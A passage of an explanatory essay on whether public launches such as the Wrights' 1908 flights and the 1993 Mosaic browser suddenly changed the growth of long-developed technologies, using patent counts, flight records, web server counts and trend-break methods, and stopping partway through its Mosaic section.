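# Product launches that suddenly popularized gradually developed technologies

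## What does it mean for a slowly developed technology to catch on suddenly?

Some technologies improve for years while few people outside the field notice, and then spread quickly after a launch, which here means a dated public release or demonstration that lets outsiders use the technology or see it work. A launch can be a free download, a flight in front of a crowd, or a product in a shop. Most people later remember its date as the start of the technology, although earlier versions already existed. This raises the question of whether anything about the technology changed on that date, or only the number of people who knew about it.

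Four launches are the most common examples. The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903 but became world famous only with their public flights in 1908. The Mosaic browser of 1993, which displayed pictures and text on the same page, introduced a broad public to the World Wide Web, which was already a few years old. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, more than a decade after other firms began selling smartphones. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, after more than four years of building language models in the same family.

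ChatGPT's launch has become a yardstick for the rest of the industry. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October 2026 that robots could have their own "ChatGPT moment" within one or two years, according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'*. In the spring of 2024, when people were already applying the phrase to music generators and self-driving cars, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that it could mean either an immense growth in popular interest or a technical milestone. The two may not have coincided even for ChatGPT, which had left OpenAI's own staff unimpressed, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled on its third anniversary.

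### Capability, attention, uptake and economic effect

When a technology "takes off", any of four things can change suddenly, and much of the confusion about launches comes from treating them as one. *Capability* is what the technology can do at a given date, whether or not anyone uses it. *Public attention* is how many people notice it, which shows up in news coverage, web searches and conversation. *Uptake* is how many people or firms use it, and how much. *Economic effect* is any measurable change it causes in output, productivity, jobs, prices or revenue.

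In early 2020, attention to video calls and use of them jumped, while the technology's capabilities stayed the same. Zoom reported a maximum of about 10 million daily meeting participants at the end of December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020. Lockdowns had sent office workers and students home, and people who had never thought about video calls suddenly needed them. Reuters' *Zoom's daily active users jumped from 10 million to over 200 million* carries a correction to its headline because the company had counted meeting participants rather than users, and a person who joins four meetings in a day counts four times. Some of the twentyfold rise may therefore come from the same people joining more meetings.

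A technology's capability can also improve suddenly while few people use the improvement. OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Use rose sharply only when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between quick and slow models automatically. Anyone counting people with *access* to the slow models would have dated their spread a year too early. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

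Economic effects come later in the same chain. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: developers build a model, developers turn it into products, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit. A launch affects the middle stages most directly, by turning a capability into something people can try, so a launch-day crowd is good evidence of attention, fair evidence of early uptake and hardly any evidence of productivity.

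### Exponential growth on two kinds of chart

Some apparent jumps come from the way people draw charts. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Suppose a new service has 100 users and grows tenfold every year, reaching 100,000 after three years. The table shows this growth as it would appear on two charts, each 30 centimetres tall.

| Year | Users | Added in the year | Height on an ordinary chart | Height on a logarithmic chart |
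|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.03 cm | 0 cm |
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.3 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 3 cm | 20 cm |
| 3 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 30 cm | 30 cm |

On the ordinary chart, where each centimetre stands for the same *number* of users, the line stays near the bottom for two years and then rises steeply, because nine tenths of all the growth falls in the final year. The service grew at the same rate throughout, but a newspaper reader shown this chart would probably ask what happened in year three. Where the curve appears to bend depends on when the chart ends, so someone who had drawn it a year earlier, with 10,000 at the top, would have seen the same steep rise in year two. Sam Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, made this point about AI in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards"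 although it is one smooth curve.

A logarithmic chart removes the illusion. Each centimetre on its vertical axis represents multiplication by the same factor, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. The number of users after t years is N = 100 × 10^t. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log N = 2 + t, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Another way to express that rate is the doubling time, which for tenfold yearly growth is log 2 ÷ log 10, or 0.30 years. The service doubled about every three and a half months, both when it had 100 users and when it had 100,000.

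On a logarithmic chart, you can also spot growth that only looks exponential. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* uses the example of the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. The gaps between them widen, so the line curves upward on an ordinary chart. But each number is a smaller multiple of the one before, falling from 4 times to 1.44 times, so the line flattens out on a logarithmic chart.

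Real growth flattens too. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong teaches business students that nothing improves exponentially forever. If the imaginary service kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from 100,000 users to 10 billion in five years, which is more people than there are on Earth. A launch that speeds up a technology's spread may therefore produce only a short period of rapid growth before the market starts to fill, so a later slowdown doesn't prove that the launch had no effect.

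### Trend breaks and discontinuities

A *trend break* is a lasting change in a quantity's growth rate. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends and then keeps its new slope. For example, book production in Western Europe had been doubling about every 104 years, and soon after the invention of the printing press it began to double about every 43, according to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

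A *discontinuity* is a jump in the measure itself. The line breaks off and resumes higher up, perhaps at its old slope. Raw size is a poor way to compare such jumps, since a metre means one thing for a bridge and another for a wristwatch, so AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts them into time:

discontinuity in years = (gain ÷ earlier yearly gain) − years that passed

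Suppose a speed record stands at 100 kilometres an hour and has been rising by 2 a year. Three years later, a new vehicle reaches 130. The gain of 30 equals 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the 3 years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 12 years. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity of 10 years or more as substantial and one of 100 or more as large. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress in one day counts as a discontinuity of zero years.

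When growth is exponential, the size of a discontinuity depends on the ratio of the new value to the old one and on the previous growth rate. Suppose a quantity grows eightfold in a single year. If it had been doubling every year, that is three years of progress in one, a discontinuity of only 2 years. If it had been growing by 2 percent a year, the same rise is about 105 years of progress, a discontinuity of about 104 years. A product in a fast-growing field can therefore have a spectacular year and still produce only a small discontinuity. For such fields, a trend break is usually more informative.

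Both definitions depend on a judgement about what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts normally assumes a linear or exponential trend, and it accepts a faster pace as the new trend only after two quick steps in a row. The choice of trend can change the result a great deal. The steamship *Great Eastern*, far larger than any ship before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was itself accelerating, which fits the earlier naval record better. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

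A technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it caught on suddenly. Many accounts credit Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for pulling the seeds out of cotton, with transforming the American South. But in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that US cotton production was on the same steep path before the gin as after it. Some producers went on using other ginning methods for at least sixty years.

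### Three questions for any launch

Public health researchers face a similar problem when they want to know whether a law that took effect on a single day did any good. They usually extend the earlier trend past that day to estimate what would have happened without the law, then compare that estimate with what did happen. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates this method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. Hospital admissions for acute heart trouble fell about 11 percent below the level projected from the earlier trend.

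Their equation needs only small changes to suit a launch at time t₀:

log Y = a + b·t + c·X + d·(t − t₀)·X

Here Y is the quantity of interest, such as the number of users, and X is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. The starting level is a, the growth rate before the launch is b, the jump at the launch is c, and the change in the growth rate after the launch is d. If c and d are both zero, the series shows no effect of the launch.

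Telling whether a launch changed a technology's growth rate requires figures from before the launch, because a chart that begins on launch day shows no earlier rate for comparison. The change also has to last to count, since a burst of curiosity can raise the numbers for only a few weeks.

**Did growth change at the launch, or before or after it?** If growth had already sped up, the launch may be a result of the boom, with a company releasing a product because the market was opening. If the change came a year or two later, the cause may be a price cut or an improved version that few people remember. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what shape of change and what delay they expect, because anyone who picks whichever shape fits best will eventually mistake random variation for an effect. The risk is greater with famous launches because people picked them out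 afterwards, knowing that a dramatic change had followed.

A sudden change after a launch or a new law may be partly due to something else that happened at the same time. Italian hospitals had been phasing in a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed the number of cases they recorded even without a smoking ban. Similarly, someone who didn't know about the pandemic might credit Zoom's growth in March 2020 to its product design. The best way to separate these causes is to look at a similar place or product that the launch or ban did not affect, or to compare several places that it reached at different dates. Such comparisons are hard to find for launches that reach the whole world at once, so part of the answer often has to remain a judgement.

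AI Impacts began collecting its cases to learn whether AI is likely to advance in sudden jumps. The launch cases are relevant to whether AI's effects on the world could arrive suddenly, since in each case people had been developing the technology for years before the public took it up. Altman expects AI's progress to follow a smooth curve, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect its effects on society to be slow and gradual even if capabilities advance quickly. Neither expectation rules out capabilities improving steadily while uptake and economic effects are *lumpy*, arriving in a few large bursts.

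## What changed when the Wright brothers flew in public in 1908?

Ferris (1910) wrote in *How It Flies*, a popular guide to aeroplanes and balloons, that the world "awakened suddenly" in 1908 to the fact that people could fly. Ferris knew that Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, had made long flights years earlier, but the public had not known this. Early fliers timed and measured many of their flights, and an economist has since counted the aeronautical patents of the period. These records can be used to check separately whether the machines, people's beliefs about them or the amount of work on them changed in 1908.

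### From twelve seconds to thirty-eight minutes

The Wrights developed their aeroplane in small steps. Between 1899 and 1905, according to the history magazine American Heritage, they built a kite, three gliders and three powered machines, applying to each what they had learned from the one before. When their 1901 glider produced far less lift than the standard tables of air pressure predicted, they stopped trusting the tables, built a wind tunnel at home and measured nearly fifty wing shapes themselves. They made almost a thousand flights in two months with their 1902 glider.

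They added an engine the next year. On December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, their first powered flight lasted 12 seconds, and their fourth covered 260 metres in 59 seconds. Five other people were there, according to *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908), the brothers' first account for general readers. In 1904 they learned to fly in circles over a cow pasture outside Dayton, but the machine would sometimes roll over sideways in a turn whatever the pilot did. They did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905, and within days their flights became much longer. On October 5 Wilbur flew 39 kilometres in 38 minutes and landed because he ran out of fuel. The flight lasted longer than all his flights of 1903 and 1904 combined, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Neither brother flew again for two years and seven months.

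The table compares the Wrights' flights with those of their rivals, using Ferris's chronicle and Jones's *The Very Earliest Early Birds*, a list of the people who piloted powered aeroplanes up to the end of 1908. The two sources differ by a few minutes on some flights, which is too little to affect the comparison.

| Date | Pilot | Place | Time in the air | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1903 | Wilbur Wright | Kitty Hawk | 59 seconds | 0.26 km |
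| November 9, 1904 | Wilbur Wright | Dayton | 5 minutes | 5 km |
| October 5, 1905 | Wilbur Wright | Dayton | 38 minutes | 39 km |
| November 12, 1906 | Alberto Santos-Dumont | Paris | 21 seconds | 0.22 km |
| January 13, 1908 | Henri Farman | Paris | 1 minute 28 seconds | 1 km |
| July 6, 1908 | Henri Farman | Paris | 20 minutes | 20 km |
| September 12, 1908 | Orville Wright | Fort Myer, Virginia | 1 hour 14 minutes | 80 km |
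| December 31, 1908 | Wilbur Wright | Le Mans | 2 hours 19 minutes | 124 km |
| November 3, 1909 | Henri Farman | Mourmelon, France | 4 hours 6 minutes | 232 km |
| October 28, 1910 | Maurice Tabuteau | Étampes, France | 6 hours | 465 km |

The Wrights' flight endurance improved fastest between December 1903 and October 1905, when hardly anyone was watching. Their longest flight doubled about every four months in that period, then about every 21 months until the end of 1908. Some of the later gain came from carrying more fuel.

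### Secrecy and disbelief

The brothers had not always avoided attention. In the spring of 1904 they invited every newspaper in Dayton to see their new machine, and about a dozen journalists came. There was almost no wind, the engine misfired, and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. Several of the journalists returned the next day and saw it glide 18 metres. When the brothers later began staying up for minutes at a time, the press took little interest. They suspected that reporters saw no real difference between an aeroplane and an airship (a steerable balloon), and airships had already flown for longer. Several hundred people saw the flights of 1905, since the pasture lay beside two busy roads and electric trolleys passed every hour. According to Lancaster's *The Wright Brothers built this plane—and changed the world forever* (2026), the first full account of the brothers'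 flights had appeared in a beekeeping journal in January 1905.

The Wrights became much more secretive once they had something to sell. They had applied for a patent in 1903 and received it in 1906, but they still feared that anyone who studied the machine could copy its controls. So they asked buyers to sign a contract before seeing a flight, or even a photograph. This made governments and investors wary, and in February 1906 the New York Herald ran the headline "Fliers or Liars?" about the brothers.

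The Wrights eventually agreed that customers could withhold payment until the machine had performed as promised. On those terms, the US Army ordered one aeroplane for $25,000 in February 1908, and a French syndicate signed a licensing deal in March. Both agreements required demonstration flights that summer, so the launch date depended on business negotiations and had little to do with technical progress. The machine the brothers tested in May 1908 was their 1905 aeroplane with a larger engine, bigger fuel tanks and two upright seats.

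The French had their own reasons for doubt. Octave Chanute, an engineer and friend of the Wrights, had lectured in France in 1903 about their gliders and shown photographs of them. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, French experimenters misunderstood the design, failed to match the Wrights' glides, and concluded that the brothers had achieved little. Nobody in Europe kept an aeroplane up for a minute until November 1907. A report of a 38-minute flight over an Ohio pasture must have sounded like a bluff to people who had managed only a few seconds.

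### Le Mans and Fort Myer

Flying was no longer new in Europe by the summer of 1908. Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, had flown 220 metres in November 1906 in front of newspaper correspondents and officials of the Aero Club of France. In January 1908 Farman, an Englishman living in France, flew a full circle of one kilometre and won a prize of 50,000 francs. Léon Delagrange, a Frenchman, flew before the King of Italy in May. Jones lists two people who had piloted an aeroplane by the end of 1905, five by the end of 1906 and twelve by the end of 1907, although some had only hopped a few metres.

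On August 8, 1908, Wilbur Wright took off from a racecourse near Le Mans before a small crowd that included several French aviators. The flight lasted less than two minutes, about a tenth as long as Farman's best flight of the month before, but the aviators in the grandstand were watching how Wilbur turned.

An aeroplane can pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll (one wing higher than the other). To turn well, a pilot banks the aeroplane, rolling it towards the inside of the turn so that part of the wings' lift pulls it round, much as a cyclist leans into a bend. European pilots mostly kept the wings level and turned with the rudder, which made the machine skid outwards. They could fly a circle this way, but slowly and at some risk.

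The Wrights controlled roll by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. In their 1901 glider, the steeper wing was supposed to rise, but it also met more air resistance and slowed down. It lost more lift by slowing down than it gained from the steeper angle, so it sank, and the glider turned the opposite way from what they expected. In 1902 they fixed this with a movable rudder linked to the wing twisting, which kept the nose from swinging the wrong way. With an elevator at the front for pitch, the pilot could then control all three movements together.

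Louis Blériot, who was building monoplanes, and Ernest Archdeacon, one of the Wrights' loudest critics, watched from the grandstand. Archdeacon publicly made amends for having accused the brothers of bluffing, according to *He Flies!*, part of an online biography of the Wrights. Delagrange, who had held the official distance record that June, saw Wilbur fly figures of eight and said, "We are beaten." A week after the first flight, the British magazine The Spectator (1908) reported that French observers now enthusiastically admitted that Wilbur was ahead of everyone else.

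Orville began flying before large crowds at Fort Myer, an army post near Washington, on September 3. Within ten days he had stayed up for well over an hour. On September 17 a propeller came loose and the machine crashed, badly injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in an aeroplane accident. Wilbur kept flying in France and had made more than a hundred flights by the end of the year, about sixty of them with passengers. His last long flight, on December 31, lasted over two hours and won the Michelin Cup and 20,000 francs for the best flight of 1908. By then, according to Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, nobody doubted that the age of flight had arrived.

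### Patents and newcomers

If the flights of 1908 set off the aviation boom, the number of people working on aeroplanes should have risen sharply after August of that year. The best evidence is *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025), a preliminary paper by an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Meyer and two assistants collected records of about 14,000 aeronautical patents from some twenty countries. They began with a large file from the European Patent Office and added patents from national archives, museum lists and journals of the time. They searched by keyword, patent category and the names of known inventors, and decided which patents to include by checking their official category or reading them. Meyer dates each patent by the year it was filed, which is closer to when the work happened than the year it was granted.

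Aeronautical patents grew by 5 to 7 percent a year until 1905, about as fast as patents in all fields. Annual filings then more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. At 6 percent a year, quadrupling would have taken about 24 years. Subtracting the three years that passed, as in the AI Impacts formula, gives a discontinuity of about 21 years. The surge came at about the same time in France, Britain, Germany and the United States.

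Repeat filings and additions to earlier patents cannot explain the rise in patents. They made up about four in ten of the patents in Meyer's data, but that share was almost the same in 1900–05 as in 1906–10. The number of publications rose in a similar way. Meyer counted them from a bibliography that Paul Brockett, a Smithsonian librarian, published in 1910, though the figures after 1909 are estimates.

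The surge kept filings far above the old trend for several years, but their growth rate did not stay higher. Filings peaked between 1909 and 1911, then declined, and fell steeply during the First World War. The samples behind Meyer's tables contain about 115 patents a year for 1900–05, 850 for 1906–10 and 910 for 1911–14. At the old growth rate, the last figure would have been about 200.

Meyer also dated each person's entry into the field by their first aeronautical patent or publication. The number of newcomers rose slowly for decades, jumped in 1907 and fell quickly after 1910. Most of those who arrived between 1908 and 1910 soon disappeared, often after a single patent. The field had always been open to almost anyone, and the patentees include dentists, jewellers, farmers and clergymen. Meyer suspects that many designs from the boom were unusable or duplicated one another. By the time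 the boom ended, a useful contribution required experience and equipment that most newcomers lacked.

These dates do not fit the popular story very well. Wilbur flew at Le Mans in August 1908, more than a year after newcomers began entering the field in large numbers. Patent filings had begun to climb in 1906, mainly because people already in the field were filing more. Designers had started turning from balloons to fixed wings even before that. Fixed-wing designs rose from less than a fifth of aeronautical patents in the 1880s to more than half after 1908, but their share rose fastest between 1903 and 1905, when hardly anyone outside the Wrights' circle knew how well they were flying. News of the Wrights' gliders may have been enough to persuade specialists, since Chanute's lecture in France dates from the same years.

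Santos-Dumont's flights in the autumn of 1906 better fit the timing of the rush of newcomers, which began a few months later. Meyer also thinks that public demonstrations around 1906 changed how people saw the field. But the effect of Santos-Dumont's flights is hard to establish, because part of the 1906 rise in patents must have come before them and reports about the Wrights were already circulating. Jones adds that the excitement over Santos-Dumont drew attention back to the Wrights' earlier and much longer flights, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

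Better engines could also have caused both the public flights and the patents. Ferris believed that the light petrol engine, which the motor industry had developed for cars, did more for the aeroplane than anything else. Santos-Dumont, Blériot, Farman and Delagrange all flew with versions of the same French engine, the Antoinette. Once inventors could buy a light engine with enough power, more of them could build a machine that left the ground, and more had a reason to patent one.

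The evidence so far rules out the 1908 flights as the start of the surge in filings, but the flights at Le Mans may still have made it larger. Filings peaked after Le Mans, and annual figures cannot show whether growth sped up in the last months of 1908. Meyer expects that monthly counts will eventually be possible.

### Controls, records and pupils after 1908

American Heritage credits Wilbur with revolutionizing European aviation after the French had floundered for six years. The most direct evidence is that Europeans changed how they controlled their aircraft. Farman fitted ailerons, movable wing surfaces that control roll, in late October 1908, less than three months after Wilbur's first flight at Le Mans.

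The French already knew of the idea, however. Santos-Dumont had tried a kind of aileron in November 1906. Robert Esnault-Pelterie, a French builder, had a monoplane with twisting wings in October 1907, and Blériot had one in April 1908. The Wrights had described the link between wings and rudder in their patent specifications. In January 1908 they also gave information about it to Alexander Graham Bell's flying group, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist*. Much of the information was therefore available before Wilbur flew in August. His flights added a demonstration of what the parts could do when a practised pilot used them together.

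Flight records give less support to the idea of a revolution. The longest flight by anyone other than the Wrights doubled about every three and a half months between November 1906 and July 1908. From then until November 1909, it doubled about every four and a half months. French pilots were already improving extremely fast before Wilbur arrived, and they did not improve faster afterwards. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because doubling becomes harder as flights get longer, and progress might have slowed more without the Wrights' example. Endurance is also a poor measure of how well a pilot can turn.

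Height records rose sharply. Wilbur set one of 110 metres in December 1908. In January 1910 Hubert Latham reached 1,000 metres, and that October Ralph Johnstone, who flew for the Wrights, reached nearly 3,000. Pilots had also begun to fly across open country, and Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909. Better control may have helped, since a pilot high up or far from an airfield has to cope with whatever wind comes. But engines were also improving, and prizes grew with the crowds, so the Wrights' share of the progress is impossible to measure.

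Their influence is easier to trace through their pupils. Wilbur taught Count Charles de Lambert and Paul Tissandier in France and Mario Calderara in Italy. De Lambert first flew alone on March 17, 1909, and a week later covered 25 kilometres. Tissandier flew 57 kilometres in May. At the Rheims flying meeting that August, de Lambert and Tissandier won the fourth and sixth prizes for endurance. The Wrights had shown Europe what good control looked like, but they lost their lead within twelve months. Farman won the endurance prize at Rheims with a flight of over three hours in a machine of his own design, and Latham came second in a French monoplane. Roger Sommer, flying a French biplane, had already beaten Wilbur's endurance record on August 7, 1909, one day short of a year after the first flight at Le Mans.

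Manufacturing spread quickly too. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes a wave of new aeroplane makers in several countries after the public flights of 1908, which relied mostly on freely available knowledge. Production was still small. The Wrights' French partner received orders for about 25 of their machines, and licensed firms in Germany and Britain built a few dozen more. *The role of patents in the history of aviation* (Hamdan-Livramento, 2018), a World Intellectual Property Organization article, reports that inventors introduced about 200 prototypes between 1903 and 1913, but manufacturers put very few of them into production and sold most of those to governments. Passenger travel and revenue were still minimal in 1911.

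The clearest change in 1908 was that people believed the Wrights. French experts who had called them bluffers changed their minds within days. The change was so sudden because the brothers had waited almost three years to show them a practical aeroplane. The technology did not suddenly improve that August, since Wilbur flew an improved version of the 1905 machine and the French were already advancing quickly. Activity, measured by patents, jumped by about two decades' worth of normal growth, but the jump began before Wilbur flew at Le Mans. The rush of newcomers had followed a public flight of 21 seconds by a machine that could barely steer, while a flight of 38 minutes near Dayton a year earlier had drawn in very few people. People deciding whether to start building an aeroplane seem to have cared more that a machine had flown in front of witnesses than how well it flew.

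## Did the Mosaic browser start the web's growth or speed it up?

Tim Berners-Lee, a software engineer at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gave the World Wide Web away almost as soon as it worked, announcing the programs on internet discussion groups in August 1991. Few people outside research institutes adopted them. In 1993 a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, and by the end of 1994 the web had grown from about a hundred sites to ten thousand. Mosaic usually gets the credit for this growth. The Illinois News Bureau's article for its tenth anniversary, for example, was titled *NCSA Web browser 'Mosaic' was catalyst for Internet growth*. But several people were counting web servers and measuring traffic in those years, and some of their figures start before Mosaic's release.

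### The web before Mosaic

By 1990 researchers had been using the internet for years to send email, copy files and log in to distant computers. The web runs on top of the internet. A web server is a computer that stores pages and sends them on request, and a browser is a program that requests pages and displays them. Links connect the pages. Older linked-document systems kept all their links in one database, which guaranteed that every link led to a document but limited the systems' size. Berners-Lee (1996), in *The World Wide Web*, calls giving up that guarantee the main compromise in the web's design. In return, anyone could set up a server and link to any other without asking permission.

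Berners-Lee's own browser, written in 1990, ran only on the NeXT, an uncommon computer. Nicola Pellow, a student at CERN, wrote a second one that ran on almost any computer but displayed only lines of text. CERN refused to pay for more versions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Browsers*, so the web team offered volunteers code to start from, and eight responded.

MacManus's *1992* describes three of the resulting browsers, all of which came out that year. Four Finnish students finished Erwise in April. Pei-Yuan Wei, a student at Berkeley, released ViolaWWW, and in November the physicist Tony Johnson released MidasWWW at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. All three had windows and clickable links, but they ran only on Unix workstations, which few people had at home. Any documentation for Erwise was in Finnish. ViolaWWW users first had to install Viola, an entire programming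 system. Even so, Berners-Lee recalled that for about a year ViolaWWW was the best way to browse the web and the main reason people set up new servers.

### What Mosaic added and what it borrowed

Marc Andreessen, a student at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, sketched a browser over the Christmas holiday of 1992 and recruited Eric Bina, an expert Unix programmer, to help write it. They modelled it on ViolaWWW and MidasWWW and used CERN's code library. Earlier browsers had bookmarks, attractive fonts, and back and forward buttons.

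Mosaic's most visible new feature was pictures within the text. Until then, a page could link to a picture, but it opened in a separate window. On February 25, 1993, Andreessen proposed a new web page instruction, IMG, that told the browser to fetch a picture and put it at that point on the page. Cybercultural's *1993* recounts that Mosaic already had IMG working. The official standard did not include it until November 1995.

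Mosaic was also reliable, and amateurs could install it. NCSA assigned teams to write versions for Unix, Windows and the Macintosh, as well as a server program for people who wanted to publish pages. According to NCSA, Andreessen followed online discussions about the web almost constantly, looked for features people wanted and kept releasing new versions. ViolaWWW and Erwise had been student projects, and no institution of NCSA's size had backed a browser before.

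Mosaic had several launch dates. W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, a timeline from the web's standards body, puts the first test version in February 1993 and working versions for Unix, Windows and Macintosh in September. The Illinois News Bureau dates the Unix release to April and the Windows and Macintosh releases to December, perhaps because it counts only finished versions. Most people with a home computer could not have used Mosaic before autumn 1993.

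Reported download figures for Mosaic are hard to reconcile. NCSA reports more than 5,000 a month by December 1993, when the New York Times put Mosaic on the front of its business section. The Illinois News Bureau reports over a million within a year of the release. At 5,000 a month, a million downloads would take more than sixteen years, so either downloads rose sharply in 1994 or the two figures measure different things.

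### Growth after the release

The best-known figures on the early web come from Matthew Gray, then a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gray wrote the Wanderer, a program that followed links from page to page and listed every site it found. He ran it monthly from June 1993. The table combines the counts in *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) with traffic on NSFNET, the main internet backbone in the United States until 1995. Gopher was a rival system that arranged documents in menus.

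| Month | Websites | Doubling time since previous count | Web's share of NSFNET traffic | Gopher's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 130 | – | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| December 1993 | 623 | 2.7 months | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| June 1994 | 2,738 | 2.8 months | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| December 1994 | 10,022 | 3.2 months | 16.0% | 3.6% |
| March 1995 | – | – | 23.9% | 2.5% |
| June 1995 | 23,500 | 4.9 months | – | – |

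The number of websites grew from 130 in June 1993 to 623 in December, a factor of 4.8 in six months, so it doubled about every 2.7 months (6 × log 2 ÷ log 4.8). On a logarithmic chart, the line is steepest at the beginning and then gradually flattens.

The Wanderer missed some sites, and Gray improved it between counts, which would make growth look faster than it was. In SIGCIS's *Origin of "Hobbes" figures for Web server growth during the 1990s*, the historian Thomas Haigh traced the figures and found that Gray published only six-monthly totals, never the monthly data. Haigh still thinks the counts may be the best available, since nobody can now crawl the web of 1993.

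The larger problem with using Gray's counts to judge Mosaic is that they start in June 1993, about four months after people began using test versions. Gray wrote in *Measuring the Growth of the Web* that he believed the web had no wide popular use before Mosaic, but his counts cannot confirm this.

### Figures that span the release

Berners-Lee began recording the load on the first web server, info.cern.ch, in the summer of 1991. The load rose tenfold every year until the summer of 1994. The line on a logarithmic chart was so straight that he could not pick out any date as more important than the others. If this server represented the whole web, Mosaic would have made no difference to the web's growth.

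In 1991 info.cern.ch represented most of the web, but by June 1994 it was one of more than 1,500 servers. Its load could therefore keep growing at the same rate while use of the web as a whole sped up. The NSFNET figures suggest that this happened. Between June 1993 and June 1994, the web's share of traffic rose twelvefold and total traffic roughly doubled, so web traffic on the backbone must have grown about 24-fold, while the load on info.cern.ch grew tenfold.

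The web's developers also kept lists of known servers, which cover the months before and after Mosaic's release. The first figure in the table below comes from MacManus, who reports what Erwise's developers remembered years later. The June 1993 figure comes from an email by Berners-Lee (1993) in *Latest NSFnet trends*, and the rest come from W3C. Where a source gives only the month, the doubling times are based on the middle of that month.

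| Date | Known servers | Doubling time since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | 12 | – |
| November 3, 1992 | 26 | about 6 months |
| January 1993 | about 50 | about 2.5 months |
| June 14, 1993 | about 75 | about 8.5 months |
| October 1993 | over 200 | about 2.8 months |
| June 1994 | over 1,500 | about 2.8 months |

The fast and slow steps in the middle depend on the figure of 50, which Haigh finds suspiciously round. Without it, growth looks steadier. The number of servers doubled about every five months from April 1992 to June 1993 (about fivefold growth per year), and then about every 2.8 months for the next year (about twentyfold).

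This change in pace is probably real, because the lists, though incomplete, seem to have missed a similar share of sites each time. In June 1993, Gray found 1.7 times as many sites as were listed, and a year later he found 1.8 times as many. If the change had come from more thorough listing, that ratio would have fallen.

The number of web servers began growing faster several months after Mosaic's first test version, a reasonable delay if people publish pages only once there are readers. Web traffic on NSFNET responded sooner. Richard Wiggins, who ran the Gopher service at Michigan State University, charted the number of packets, the small units in which the internet carries data. The web barely shows up in January and February 1993 but is several times larger in March. Its share then roughly doubles each month, from 0.066 percent in April to 0.143 percent in May and 0.276 percent in June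 (June figure from Wiggins 1993, *PS chart*).

The timing of the web's growth fits Mosaic's release very well, but growth from almost nothing is nearly always fast. Gopher traffic on the same backbone went from 5 megabytes in December 1991 to 100 gigabytes in May 1993, according to the Internet Society. That 20,000-fold rise meant doubling about every five weeks, and most of it happened before Mosaic existed. The web had begun in Europe, while NSFNET carried mainly American traffic, so part of the jump in March may only reflect the web's arrival in the United States.

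The web's tiny starting point also explains some of the extreme statistics of the time. DomainGang's *Domain time capsule* reprints a 1993 guide in which web traffic on NSFNET grew 414-fold between January and August. *How popular is the Web?* (1994) gives a 187-fold increase from January to December. Both could be right only if web traffic had halved that autumn, when every other series was rising. A list of internet facts that circulated in December 1993 put the web's annual growth at 341,634 percent. Bohn (1993), in *Internet statistics" (factoids)*, objected that such a number is almost meaningless without the starting level and the dates.

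The best evidence against Mosaic's importance comes from Paxson's (1994) *Growth Trends in Wide-Area TCP Connections*, which analysed month-long records of connections between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California and the outside world. In five samples between March 1992 and April 1994, web connections grew about 300-fold a year, doubling roughly every six weeks. The first two samples came before Mosaic's first test version and the last two well after it. Paxson reports one sustained growth rate for the whole period, and the only possible change in the growth of web data volume was a slowdown in autumn 1993.

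A rate of 300-fold a year for two years means a 90,000-fold increase, so the first sample must have contained only a handful of connections. A few curious scientists alone could have produced the early growth. Scientists were also the web's first audience, so a research laboratory would have discovered it earlier than most places. Paxson warns against generalising from a single site. But the laboratory's records show that web use could grow explosively before Mosaic, at least among people who had Unix workstations and a reason to try it.

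### The other changes of 1993

At least four other things changed in 1993 or were already changing, and any of them could have helped the web.

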